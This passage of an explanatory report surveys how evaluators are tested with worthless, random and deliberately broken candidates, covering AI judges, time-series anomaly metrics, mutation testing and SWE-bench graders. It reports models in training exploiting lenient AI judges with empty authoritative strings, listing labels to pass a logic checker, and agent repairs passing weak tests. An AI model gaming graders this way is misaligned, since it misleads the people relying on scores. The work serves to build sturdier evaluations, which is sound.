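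Huang and colleagues had made this judge by fine-tuning a weaker one, which improved it on the usual measures. The new judge recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But its acceptance of answers that merely asserted their own correctness authoritatively rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. In training, the model exploited the new judge but not the old one. Measuring a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can't replace testing it with worthless ones, because few ordinary answers are lone symbols.

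### What repairs achieve

Retraining the judge has the best results so far. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted their ten strings 12.6% of the time on average. An existing judge, fine-tuned from the same model on 160,000 marked answers, accepted them 1.1% of the time. They added 20,000 examples, each the first sentence of a solution with the label "NO", and the average fell to 0.1%. The worst case fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The ten test strings were not in the training data, so the judge could not have memorised them. Its agreement with human markers stayed practically the same, at 0.90 against 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the added examples did not make it noticeably harsher on good answers.

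Most of that improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning does not reliably protect a judge. General-Verifier, another specialised judge, accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and Huang and colleagues' judge got worse after fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues recommend judges that give a verdict directly over judges that write out their reasoning first. Two direct judges from the xVerify family accepted at most about 1% of most kinds of worthless answer. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against the larger one, the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. They attribute the difference to written reasoning, which a misleading answer can steer. This can't fully explain the results, because Zhao and colleagues' standard instructions also required a bare "YES" or "NO", and Llama-3-70B still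 accepted most of the strings. xVerify's developers trained it specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may matter more than the form of the verdict.

The simplest fix is to leave the question out, so that the judge has only the response and the reference answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of the ten strings from 87.6% to zero, and on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. This suggests that the judge had been solving the problems itself. On a set of open-ended questions, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question in such cases to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

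Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts, a popular way to improve accuracy, gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Five verdicts from one model tend to repeat its mistakes. Combining different models may not help much either, since Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges make such similar errors that they amount to about two independent votes.

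Blocking the offending string with a rule is the least effective repair. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one kind of worthless answer blocked. The model exploited the judge in all four, either with the same kind as before or with another that the rule did not cover. Blocking the kind that had originally won delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. There are also many possible substitutes for a blocked string. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their strings and found, for instance, that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as the answer to 16.1% of the GSM8K problems. Testers should therefore check any repair with strings that were not used to make it.

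### Answers that list every possibility

A constant answer can also pass simple string-matching graders. Many of them check whether the reply contains the right answer, so that "The capital is Paris" counts as well as "Paris". A reply that lists every capital in the world passes every question that asks for a capital.

According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent that prints the whole database would pass the τ-bench tasks graded by checking the reply for database text, which are 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. The paper also states that listing every answer inflates τ-bench scores by 40%. A do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, and printing the database also leaves it unchanged, so the 40% looks like the sum of that 38% and the 2%. If so, listing answers adds one of the 50 airline tasks to the 19 that a do-nothing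 agent already passes.

WebArena's matching has the same weakness, because it does not penalize irrelevant text in a reply. Listing accounts for only part of the small inflation already described, so its measured effects on these two benchmarks are modest. However, neither estimate comes from an optimizer that was rewarded for listing.

Models can learn a related shortcut in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an inductive logic benchmark in which a model must find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels. After training against it, models listed each example's label instead of stating a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

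A grader can keep extra answers from raising a score by requiring one final answer in a stated format, or by counting wrong extras as errors, as the F1 measure did in the repaired ComtradeBench. Graders that search for a phrase should also handle negation, because "not Paris" contains "Paris". A null solution that joins all the benchmark's reference answers into a single reply tests whether a grader rewards extra answers, and a strict grader will fail it on every question.

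### Candidates that receive only part of the question

Blind candidates became well known through research on language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. But in 2018 several research groups trained simple classifiers on only the hypotheses of SNLI, a large and widely used dataset, and these classifiers were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-third for guessing. Adam Poliak and colleagues called this kind of classifier a hypothesis-only model.

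The cause was habits in how people had written the sentences. SNLI's workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. To contradict a premise, for instance, they often used words like "nobody", so a classifier could learn that "nobody" usually means contradiction without learning anything about inference. The grader worked correctly, since it only compared the predicted label with the right one. No constant candidate would have revealed the problem, because a constant scores about a third when three labels are almost equally common.

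The same check works wherever an input has separable parts. For questions about pictures, the tester removes the picture. In early picture-question datasets, a candidate that ignored the picture and answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions, because people rarely asked about things that weren't there. For multiple-choice tests, the tester removes the question and keeps the options. A candidate may still be able to pick the right option because it is longer or more carefully worded than the others, or because it is the only one that shares something with each of them.

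Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test with the questions and 50% without them. Guessing would give 25%, so 25 of the model's 55 points above chance (45%) did not require the questions.

Those 25 points are harder to interpret. A simple classifier that scores well on hypotheses alone must be using surface clues, but a modern language model can often guess the question from the four options and answer it from real knowledge. It may also have seen the test during training and remember the right option. A high blind score therefore shows that the model didn't need the question, but the model may still have the ability being tested. Testing a much weaker model blind as well helps separate these explanations, because crude clues such as option length will help that model too.

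Testers commonly repair a test by removing the items that a blind model gets right, but if they run the model only once, they also remove sound questions that it guessed correctly. On a four-option test with no leaks, one blind run would remove about a quarter of the items. Repeating the run with the options in a different order each time, and removing only the items that the model keeps getting right, avoids most of these mistaken removals.

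## Random candidates and the score chance can reach

A random candidate might guess among the options, press arbitrary keys or give every data point an arbitrary score. An empty or constant candidate usually scores the same each time, but a random candidate's score varies from run to run, so its score floor is a distribution. The average is the right comparison for a single run. The upper end matters when someone reports the best of many attempts, because some will score well above the average by luck.

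### Why the floor has to be measured

The average score of a random candidate can sometimes be calculated. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests how well agents learn how small simulated environments work. One kind of task offers six options, so a random guess is right a sixth of the time. Another asks the agent to reach a goal, and there is no obvious formula for the odds of doing so by chance. The developers therefore ran an agent that moves and clicks at random, about 50 times per environment. Across 43 planning tasks, it reached the goal with an average probability of 0.40, so an agent that succeeds half the time on these tasks is only slightly better than chance.

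Floors also differ between tasks that look alike. ProcGen is a set of video games with computer-generated levels, which researchers use to test whether trained agents can handle levels they haven't seen. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) scored random play on the same levels and with the same code as the trained agents, a measurement that takes minutes. The floor was −2.66 in one game and 3.28 in another. In the game heist, trained agents averaged 2.88 on unfamiliar levels, which was statistically indistinguishable from random play's 3.15.

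Candidates can also score below chance. In another game, miner, the trained agents scored 5.93 when they drew each action from their learned probabilities, against a floor of 1.17. When they always took their most likely action, they scored 0.60, below the floor in all six runs. Keshari suggests that an agent with only a slight preference may repeat a failing route forever, while random play eventually leaves it.

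A common way to account for the floor is to rescale scores so that chance gets 0 and perfection gets 1. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trace the formula to research on clustering, where even a random grouping partly matches the right one:

adjusted score = (score − chance average) / (best possible score − chance average)

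With a floor of 0.40, the formula turns a success rate of 0.50 into 0.17. It uses only the average, so it does not correct for someone reporting the best of many random tries.

### Point adjustment

The best-documented case of misjudging the score chance can reach comes from research on detecting anomalies in time series. A detector takes a stream of measurements, such as readings from a server or spacecraft, and gives each time point an anomaly score. Points that score above a threshold are flagged. The evaluator compares the flags with anomalies that people have labelled, most of which last for many consecutive points.

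The usual measure is F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of flagged points that are anomalous, and *R* is recall, the share of anomalous points that the detector flagged.

For years, most researchers in the field applied *point adjustment* before computing F1. If a detector flags at least one point in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator treats the whole stretch as flagged. The reasoning is that an operator who gets one alert during a fault will look at the data and find the rest of the fault.

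Suppose a series has 10,000 points, including one 500-point anomaly. A detector ignores the data and flags each point independently with a probability of 1%. On average, it flags 100 points, five of them inside the anomaly. The chance that it flags at least one point there is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
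| Before adjustment | 5 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After adjustment | 500 | 95 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The argument about the operator justifies the recall of 1.00, since the operator did get an alert during the fault, but not the precision of 0.84, because 95 of the 100 alerts were false alarms. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of these metrics, recommends combining the unadjusted precision with the share of anomalies detected. The random detector would then score about 0.10.

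The flaw is worst when anomalies are long. If the same 500 anomalous points came in ten stretches of 50, the detector would hit each stretch only 39% of the time, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.50. According to the survey, the anomalies in the paper that introduced point adjustment were much shorter than those in some of the datasets others later applied it to.

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), Kim, Choi and colleagues discovered that random scores could beat published methods. They proved that a random detector's adjusted F1 can get close to 1 when anomalies are long, then compared random scores with seven published detectors on five standard datasets: SWaT and WADI from water-system testbeds, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from server machines.

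| Dataset | Anomalous points | Best published detector, adjusted F1 | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Random scores, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.3% | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| WADI | 5.8% | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 4.2% | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.080 |

Random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD, where anomalies average 90 points long, while those in the other datasets last hundreds or thousands of points.

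Even the plain F1 in the last column is not zero. Kim and colleagues gave every method its best threshold, which for random scores is low enough to flag nearly every point. A constant candidate that flags every point has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of anomalous points, *a*, so its F1 is 2*a* / (1 + *a*). This formula reproduces the last column to within 0.004. A plain F1 of 0.22 is therefore no better than chance on SMAP but well above chance on SMD.

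The survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls point adjustment unsuited to rigorous comparison of methods, but *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), which presents a new detector, still reports it as one of three widely adopted metrics. The detector paper also reports one of the replacements for point adjustment.

### The replacements and their floors

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which credits the whole stretch only if the detector flagged more than K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector in the example would need to flag more than 100 of the 500 points. It flags about five, so its score stays at 0.02. But a random detector that flags 22% of all points meets the requirement about 85% of the time and then scores 0.32. The score chance can reach is much lower than under point adjustment, but it depends on how often the detector raises an alarm.

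Other replacements give partial credit for near misses. *Affiliation F1* measures how far the flagged points are from the true anomalies, and how far the anomalies are from the nearest flags. *VUS* (volume under the surface) adds a tolerance zone around each anomaly and averages over all thresholds and many zone widths. It has two versions, based on different curves:

- The ROC version builds on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous point gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores average 0.5.
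- The precision-recall version builds on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls. For random scores, it is close to the share of points that are anomalous.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, measured the floors of 22 metrics. They compared four real detectors with three kinds of random prediction, each run 20 times, on synthetic series and three real benchmarks. The table shows six of the metrics. The fourth column applies the chance-correction formula to the averages, and the last gives the gap between real and random detectors divided by the typical spread in scores.

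| Metric | Random | Real | Corrected for chance | Gap relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.057 | 0.714 | 0.70 | 39.0 |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.505 | 0.873 | 0.74 | 24.9 |
| PA%K | 0.077 | 0.741 | 0.72 | 17.1 |
| Temporal distance | 0.896 | 0.904 | 0.08 | 4.3 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.593 | 0.840 | 0.61 | 3.9 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.433 | 0.842 | 0.72 | 3.7 |

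Temporal distance is the sum of the distances between flagged and true anomalies, rescaled here so that higher is better. A detector that scores 0.90 on this metric may still be useless.

After correction for chance, point-adjusted F1 and PA%K both come out at 0.72. They differ in the last column because random scores vary far more under point adjustment. Random detectors averaged only 0.433 on point-adjusted F1, well below the figures from Kim and colleagues, probably in part because Yang and colleagues made the detectors flag about as many points as were truly anomalous instead of choosing the best threshold. The score chance can reach depends on the metric, the dataset and the way of guessing, so nobody can look it up for the metric alone.

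Tolerance for near misses also raises the score that random candidates get. Sylligardos and colleagues found that random scores average 0.03 on the precision-recall version of VUS with no tolerance zone, and 0.16 with zones of up to 128 points. Their variant sets the zone for each anomaly by how far the detector beats a random baseline, which lowers the random score to 0.04.

### One attempt against the best of 41

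*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Zongye Lyu, 2026) is the most thorough test of the replacements. It measures how often a detector with no skill can match a real one, and how that rate changes with the number of attempts. Zongye Lyu is not the Lyu who worked on the study of AI judges and worthless strings.

Lyu tested 12 metrics, with point-adjusted F1 as a control because its weakness was already known. The main data were the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with exactly one anomaly. A typical anomaly lasts about 100 points in a series of 30,000. Five other benchmarks had denser anomalies, but one of them, PSM, has only one series, which is too few for a meaningful percentage.

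There were five kinds of no-skill detector:

- independent random noise;
- a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, so the scores form a smooth, wandering line;
- a single spike in a random place;
- a regular train of spikes;
- a constant.

Lyu ran the constant once and each of the others ten times, which gave 41 attempts per series. A no-skill attempt succeeded on a series if it reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. Lyu classed a metric as gameable if no-skill attempts succeeded on at least a quarter of the series.

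| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Attempts needed to pass 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| Range-based area under ROC curve | 5% | 27% | 64% | 9 |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | more than 41 |
| VUS, precision-recall version | 2% | 5% | 8% | more than 41 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | more than 41 |

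With a single attempt, none of the 11 replacement metrics was gameable on any benchmark, so the replacements fixed the problem on that test. With the best of several attempts, affiliation F1 did worse than point-adjusted F1, the method it was meant to improve on, which reached 76% at 41 attempts. The ROC and precision-recall versions of VUS come in the same software package, and people often report them interchangeably. But the best of 41 attempts matched the real detectors under only the ROC version on 131 series, and under only the precision-recall version on none.

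Weakness in Lyu's six detectors can't explain why random attempts matched them on affiliation F1 and the ROC metrics. On the series where random attempts succeeded, the real detectors already scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so stronger detectors would have had almost no room to do better. Weak detectors do explain the result for a range-based precision-recall area. That metric looked gameable on 52% of series, but the real detectors typically scored only 0.19 on those series, and Lyu discounts the result.

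The pattern held on the two spacecraft datasets but not everywhere. On SMD, where the real detectors were strongest, even the best of 41 rarely matched them. On NAB, a collection of streaming data from sources such as computer systems and transport, the best of 41 succeeded on 25% of series under the precision-recall version of VUS and on 35% under range-based F1. Every metric was vulnerable to random candidates on at least one benchmark.

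### Why luck climbs faster under some metrics

The earlier calculation for false acceptances over many tries also applies to scores. If one random attempt scores below *x* with probability *F*, the best of *N* independent attempts scores below *x* with probability *F*^*N*. This best score, an order statistic, tends to rise with *N*, at a rate that depends on how widely single attempts vary.

Random walks get widely varying results under ROC metrics because they are so smooth that the 100 points of a short anomaly all get nearly the same score. The area under the ROC curve is then roughly the share of the series that scores below the anomaly, and any value from 0 to 1 is about equally likely. A single walk therefore beats 0.9 about 10% of the time, and the best of ten does so about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

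Independent noise behaves differently because 100 separate random scores average out. The area under its ROC curve is usually within about 0.03 of 0.5, and even the best of 41 barely passes 0.55. This fits Lyu's finding that random walks were the most effective no-skill detectors against ROC metrics. It probably also explains why the area under the ROC curve did so well in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, whose random predictions included bursts but no smooth walks, and whose synthetic series had much denser anomalies. A null-solution test that used only independent noise would not have revealed this weakness.

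The same lucky walk scores close to zero on a precision-recall metric. If it ranks the anomaly above 90% of a 30,000-point series, about 3,000 normal points still rank higher, and these false alarms keep precision from rising above about 3%. The best real detectors typically reach an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5. To match them, a walk would have to peak almost exactly on the anomaly, which by the same approximation happens once in several hundred attempts. Forty-one attempts are therefore too few on most series, but an optimizer that tries thousands of candidates would probably find such a walk.

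Random candidates get a high average score on affiliation F1. Its precision is the probability of beating a random prediction, so random flags get about 0.5. Scattered flags are also bound to include one near any anomaly, so recall is close to 1. The resulting F1 is about 0.67, and the median Lyu measured for one random attempt was 0.68. The metric also gives nearly full credit to a detection that misses an anomaly by four times the anomaly's length. Two or three random attempts are often enough to reach 0.9.

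### Comparing a search with equally persistent luck

If an optimizer tries *N* candidates and reports the best, that candidate should have to outscore the best of *N* random candidates under the same evaluator. Beating the average random candidate proves little, because the best of many random candidates can score well above average by chance. Whether random search competes with more sophisticated methods is a separate question about the optimizer, not the evaluator.

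*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) applies this rule to a whole search. Its developers tried many methods of predicting which research topics would take off, and each method placed 120 bets. Choosing the best method after the fact could have produced an impressive result by luck, so they kept every method's predictions fixed, shuffled the record of which topics had succeeded, and picked the best method again. In 20,000 shuffles, the best method never got more than 47 of its 120 bets right. A perfect forecaster would have got 114 on the real record. On an earlier version of the benchmark, their best combination of methods got 88 right when they chose it after seeing the scores, and 82 when they repeated the procedure without seeing them.

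Shuffling the answers, unlike generating *N* independent random candidates, preserves the similarity among an optimizer's candidates. This is an advantage because those candidates usually resemble one another, and a thousand near copies have far fewer chances to score well by luck than a thousand unrelated guesses. However, shuffling only works if the search can run again on the shuffled answers or if its candidates don't depend on the answers.

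Where neither method is practical, a formula gives a rough estimate. If scores vary by chance with standard deviation τ, the best of *K* exceeds the average by about τ√(2 ln *K*). *Winning by Peeking* (2026) applies this to Orcetra, a tool that automatically builds prediction models and had reported the best of about 40 test scores per dataset. For 40 candidates, the formula gives 2.7 standard deviations, though the exact figure for independent, normally distributed scores is about 2.2. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best competitor was smaller than the predicted inflation. The real inflation was probably smaller than predicted, because candidates tested on the same data share much of their chance variation.

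*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) examines automated searches for strategies that must beat the best score luck would produce, given the number of candidates and the spread of their scores. Estimating that spread from the search's own candidates is risky, because adding mediocre near copies narrows it and can lower the threshold even as the number of candidates grows. An optimizer could therefore make its own test easier. A threshold measured with separate random candidates doesn't have this weakness.

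Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes some of the luck from its score. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) simulates an open contest that pays for improvements on the current best score. An entrant with 100 useless candidates earns $16,707 if the payment depends on the same runs that decided acceptance, and $6,172 if it depends on fresh ones. The entrant probably still earns money with fresh runs because an unlucky one costs them nothing. These earnings disappear once each entry costs about $62.

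Measuring the highest scores that chance can reach takes many random runs. To beat the best of 41 random attempts with 95% confidence, a result must score higher than 99.87% of single random attempts (0.95^(1/41)), a level that one random attempt in 800 reaches. Ten random runs give a fair idea of the average but almost no information about that level. Random candidates need no training and usually no AI model, so most of the work in running thousands of them is scoring.

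### CogArena's random agent

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used random play to repair the *CogArena* benchmark before publishing results from it. In CogArena, AI agents take ten psychology experiments through a web browser, as online volunteers do. The benchmark scores each session on whether the agent finished, how accurately it performed, and whether its data show *signatures*, the patterns people reliably produce, such as answering more accurately when a task gets easier. A signature earns full marks if a statistical test finds it at the 5% significance level, and half marks if the data point in the expected direction but the result isn't significant.

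The developers' random agent presses a randomly chosen valid key on every trial. They ran it ten times on each experiment, and it passed several signatures too easily. In a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate, one signature had required only that the agent sometimes cooperate, which random play nearly always does. The replacement requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated, and the random agent never passed it. In a game about combining elements to discover new ones, the developers dropped a signature that random play triggered by oversampling certain elements. They tightened the other two so that an agent has to exceed random play's highest result.

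Afterwards, the random agent passed no signature in more than two of its ten sessions. Overall, it passed 15 of the 384 tests that had enough data, or about 4%, which is about what tests at the 5% level should produce by chance. The number of runs affects what we can conclude from the signatures it never passed. The zeros in the element game are partly by design, because the developers set the limits from random play.

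The benchmark gives the random agent 31 points out of 100. About half of these are for finishing, which a script that presses keys always does. Most of the signature points are half marks, because random data fairly often point in the right direction. Fernandez and colleagues tried three other marking rules, and the gap in signature scores between the AI models and the random agent changed by at most 0.021. They kept the half marks and show the random agent's score beside every score on the leaderboard.

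The floor changes how to interpret the models' scores. The four inexpensive models tested averaged between 26 and 59 points. The lowest, an open-weight Qwen model, scored below the random agent mainly because it abandoned many experiments early. The best, a small Gemini model, scored about 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score. In an experiment about when to leave a depleted food patch for a new one, all four scored below chance because they almost never left. The evaluator was working properly there, and the models' strategy was worse than random choice.

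Two details weaken the comparison. In the element game, the random agent made 80 attempts while the models could make up to 200, so the floor comes from a smaller budget. The reported floor is also an average of ten sessions. That suits the models in the study, which each had ten sessions per experiment, but the same model often scored zero on signatures in one session and well above zero in another. A submission chosen as the best of several sessions should be compared with the random agent's best sessions, not its average.

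## Candidates broken on purpose

An empty candidate usually fails the first check, so it can't reveal faults in later ones. Suppose a grader looks for an output file, checks its format, then compares its contents with the right answer. A candidate that produces no file fails immediately, even if the comparison would accept anything. A candidate broken on purpose supplies a correctly formatted file with one error, so its score depends on whether the grader catches that error. On ComtradeBench, for instance, the original scorer gave invented records far more points than an empty data file.

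The difference is larger on SWE-bench. An agent that changes nothing solves almost none of the benchmark's bug-repair tasks, but roughly two thousand apparently wrong repairs by leading agents have passed.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, also scores a test suite. It uses copies of the working program, called *mutants*, that each contain one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

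mutation score = mutants caught / mutants that really are faulty

For example, the function `larger(a, b)` takes two whole numbers and returns *a* if *a* > *b* and *b* otherwise. The table shows what the original and four mutants return for two inputs.

| Version | `larger(3, 1)` | `larger(1, 3)` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 |
| Mutant A: > becomes < | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant B: always returns *b* | 1 | 3 |
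| Mutant C: always returns *a* | 3 | 1 |
| Mutant D: > becomes ≥ | 3 | 3 |

A single test, that `larger(3, 1)` returns 3, catches mutants A and B. Mutant D is not faulty, because it behaves differently only when *a* and *b* are equal, and then returning either gives the same result. That leaves three faulty mutants, so the mutation score is 2/3. Mutant C survives because no test has a larger second number. Adding a test for `larger(1, 3)` raises the score to 3/3.

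Those two tests are still poor, because a program that returns 3 for every input passes both. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward expected small faults to be informative because programmers usually write something close to a correct program. An optimizer's output need not be close to correct, as with GenProg's empty list. Mutants and constant candidates expose different weaknesses, so a tester needs both.

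### Deleting a whole function

Extreme mutation testing removes everything a function does and checks whether any test fails. If the function returns nothing, the tool empties it. If it returns a value, the tool makes it always return a fixed one, such as 0 or an empty piece of text. The tool usually tries two fixed values, because one might be right by luck. A function that should return true or false counts as untested only if the tests pass both when it always returns true and when it always returns false.

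In 2016 Rainer Niedermayr and colleagues used the name *pseudo-tested methods* for functions that tests run but whose contents can be deleted without any test failing. ("Method" is the Java word for a function that belongs to an object.) *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a list that keeps a version number. Adding an item also calls a method that raises the version number by one. The test adds an item and checks that the list's size is 1, but it never checks the version number, so it still passes when the method's contents are deleted.

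Pseudo-tested methods are common. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the mutated methods were pseudo-tested. Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined more than 28,000 methods in 21 open-source Java projects and found pseudo-tested ones in every project. Niedermayr and colleagues had also found them in every project they studied, including those with high *coverage*. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, so it doesn't measure whether they check what that code does.

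Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth the extra work of testing. Skipping the rest is reasonable for a team whose members don't delete working code. It is riskier when an optimizer is searching against the evaluator, because deleting the code may be the easiest change available.

A benchmark builder can do the same with a reference solution by emptying one function at a time and scoring each version. If the score doesn't fall, the evaluator isn't measuring what that function does.

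### Broken candidates that turn out to work

Mutant D is an *equivalent mutant*, one that looks broken but always behaves correctly. Counting it as a survivor would cut the final score from 100% to 75%, and the tester would then look for a test that cannot exist. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so testers have to judge doubtful cases individually. Many skip this step, and the formula that Vera-Pérez and colleagues use divides by all mutants. A score somewhat below 100% may then reflect harmless mutants instead of weak tests.

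Deleting a whole function can also be harmless. Java objects have a `hashCode` method, which returns a number used to find them quickly. Different objects may share a number, so a version that always returns 0 is slow but legal. Vera-Pérez and colleagues left out `hashCode` methods for that reason, along with other trivial or outdated methods.

A repair with one line missing may still work, unlike a blank answer to a question that has an answer. For *Veritas*, a system that generates graders automatically, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made broken candidates for SWE-bench tasks by dropping one added line from each correct repair. Whenever the official grader's verdict contradicted the intended label, someone settled the case by hand.

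The clearest way to prove a candidate worthless is to find an input that the task allows and the candidate gets wrong. For the seaborn repair described earlier, one such input is a data set with only an *x* value missing. If the tester can't find such an input, the candidate's score shouldn't count against the evaluator yet.

### Wrong code that passes the tests

KernelBench is a benchmark in which AI models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its grader runs each kernel on random tensors (grids of numbers) and compares the output with that of a trusted version. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the grader varied only the numbers and never the tensors' shapes or layout in memory, so a kernel that worked for only one shape could pass. The grader overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points in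 a set produced by an automated search. Searches tend to find such gaps, so the error may be smaller for kernels written without a search.

A single mutant would have shown that the tests miss a hard-coded tensor size. If the tester replaces the tensor's size in a correct kernel with the number used in the tests, the kernel gives wrong results for every other size but still passes. Random inputs can also fail to expose a broken kernel. ReLU returns 0 for any negative number, so a kernel that always outputs 0 would pass a test with only negative inputs.

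Agents had already submitted thousands of repairs to SWE-bench, so researchers could look for broken candidates among them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) used an AI model to write extra tests for each task and ran them on the project's own fix and the agents' repairs. Two of the researchers reviewed each case where a repair behaved differently from the fix. They found 36 tasks with weak tests. On those tasks, 28.4% of the repairs that had passed in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, were wrong, as were 15.7% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Weak tests and errors in how the grader read test results together caused 345 wrong repairs to be marked as correct.

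Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a project with the same first author, added mutants. Their method works like this:

1. An AI model writes new tests, aiming at the parts of the program that the correct fix affects.
2. A model writes mutant repairs that pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault. Three models then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the bug and whether it is in fact equivalent to the correct fix.
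3. If a faulty mutant passes the new tests, a model writes another test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the tests are too strict, and a model loosens them.

In one task, the program had to hand a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. A new test used a password that wasn't text, and 25 repairs that had passed the original test failed the new one because they didn't convert the password to text.

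The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing repairs (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same repairs. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Half of the 500 tasks had let at least one rejected repair through, compared with about 5% in the earlier study. Most of the gain came from writing more tests, since the method strengthened 198 tasks without the mutants and 251 with them.

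Some of the 2,184 may be correct repairs that the new tests reject unfairly, since the model that wrote the tests could see the correct fix. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required details of that fix. They loosened or removed those tests before counting, and they report a false-rejection rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of valid repairs rejected, which nobody has measured. Leaving those 53 tasks as they were cuts the number of rejected repairs to 1,683, or 15.2%, which is a safer figure to quote.

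A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on the easier SWE-bench Verified.

### Broken candidates for evaluators that models write

AI models now write graders as well as solutions, partly because training needs tasks in large numbers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested how good these graders are. For each of 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks, a model received the instructions and environment that an agent would get and wrote a *verifier*, a program that passes or fails candidates. The researchers then ran each verifier on hidden candidates, 4,993 in all, from four groups:

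- The reference solution is the task's known correct answer.
- Valid variants are also correct, but have different formatting or reach the goal by another route.
- Ordinary errors are unfinished or slightly wrong, or break something else.
- Attacks exploit gaps in the checks, fake signs of success or interfere with the verifier.

The table shows the share of candidates that verifiers judged wrongly, calculated from the published counts. For candidates that should pass, the share includes cases where the verifier crashed or gave no verdict.

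| Group | Candidates | Correct verdict | All 19 models | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass | 46% | 31% | 41% |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Pass | 47% | 36% | 44% |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Fail | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| Attacks | 798 | Fail | 13% | 11% | 1% |

GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but testing only worthless candidates would put GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers well ahead of Astra's. Sol's verifiers accepted only about 1% of errors and attacks, but they also failed to accept more than 40% of the correct solutions.

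For the nine models with detailed records, verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task produced between 88% and 96% of the wrong rejections. Such a verifier gets a perfect result on a null-solution test, even though it is itself a null solution to the problem of writing a verifier. Yin and colleagues therefore score models by adding the percentage of good candidates accepted to the percentage of bad ones rejected and subtracting 100, so that accepting everything and rejecting everything both score 0. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.1.

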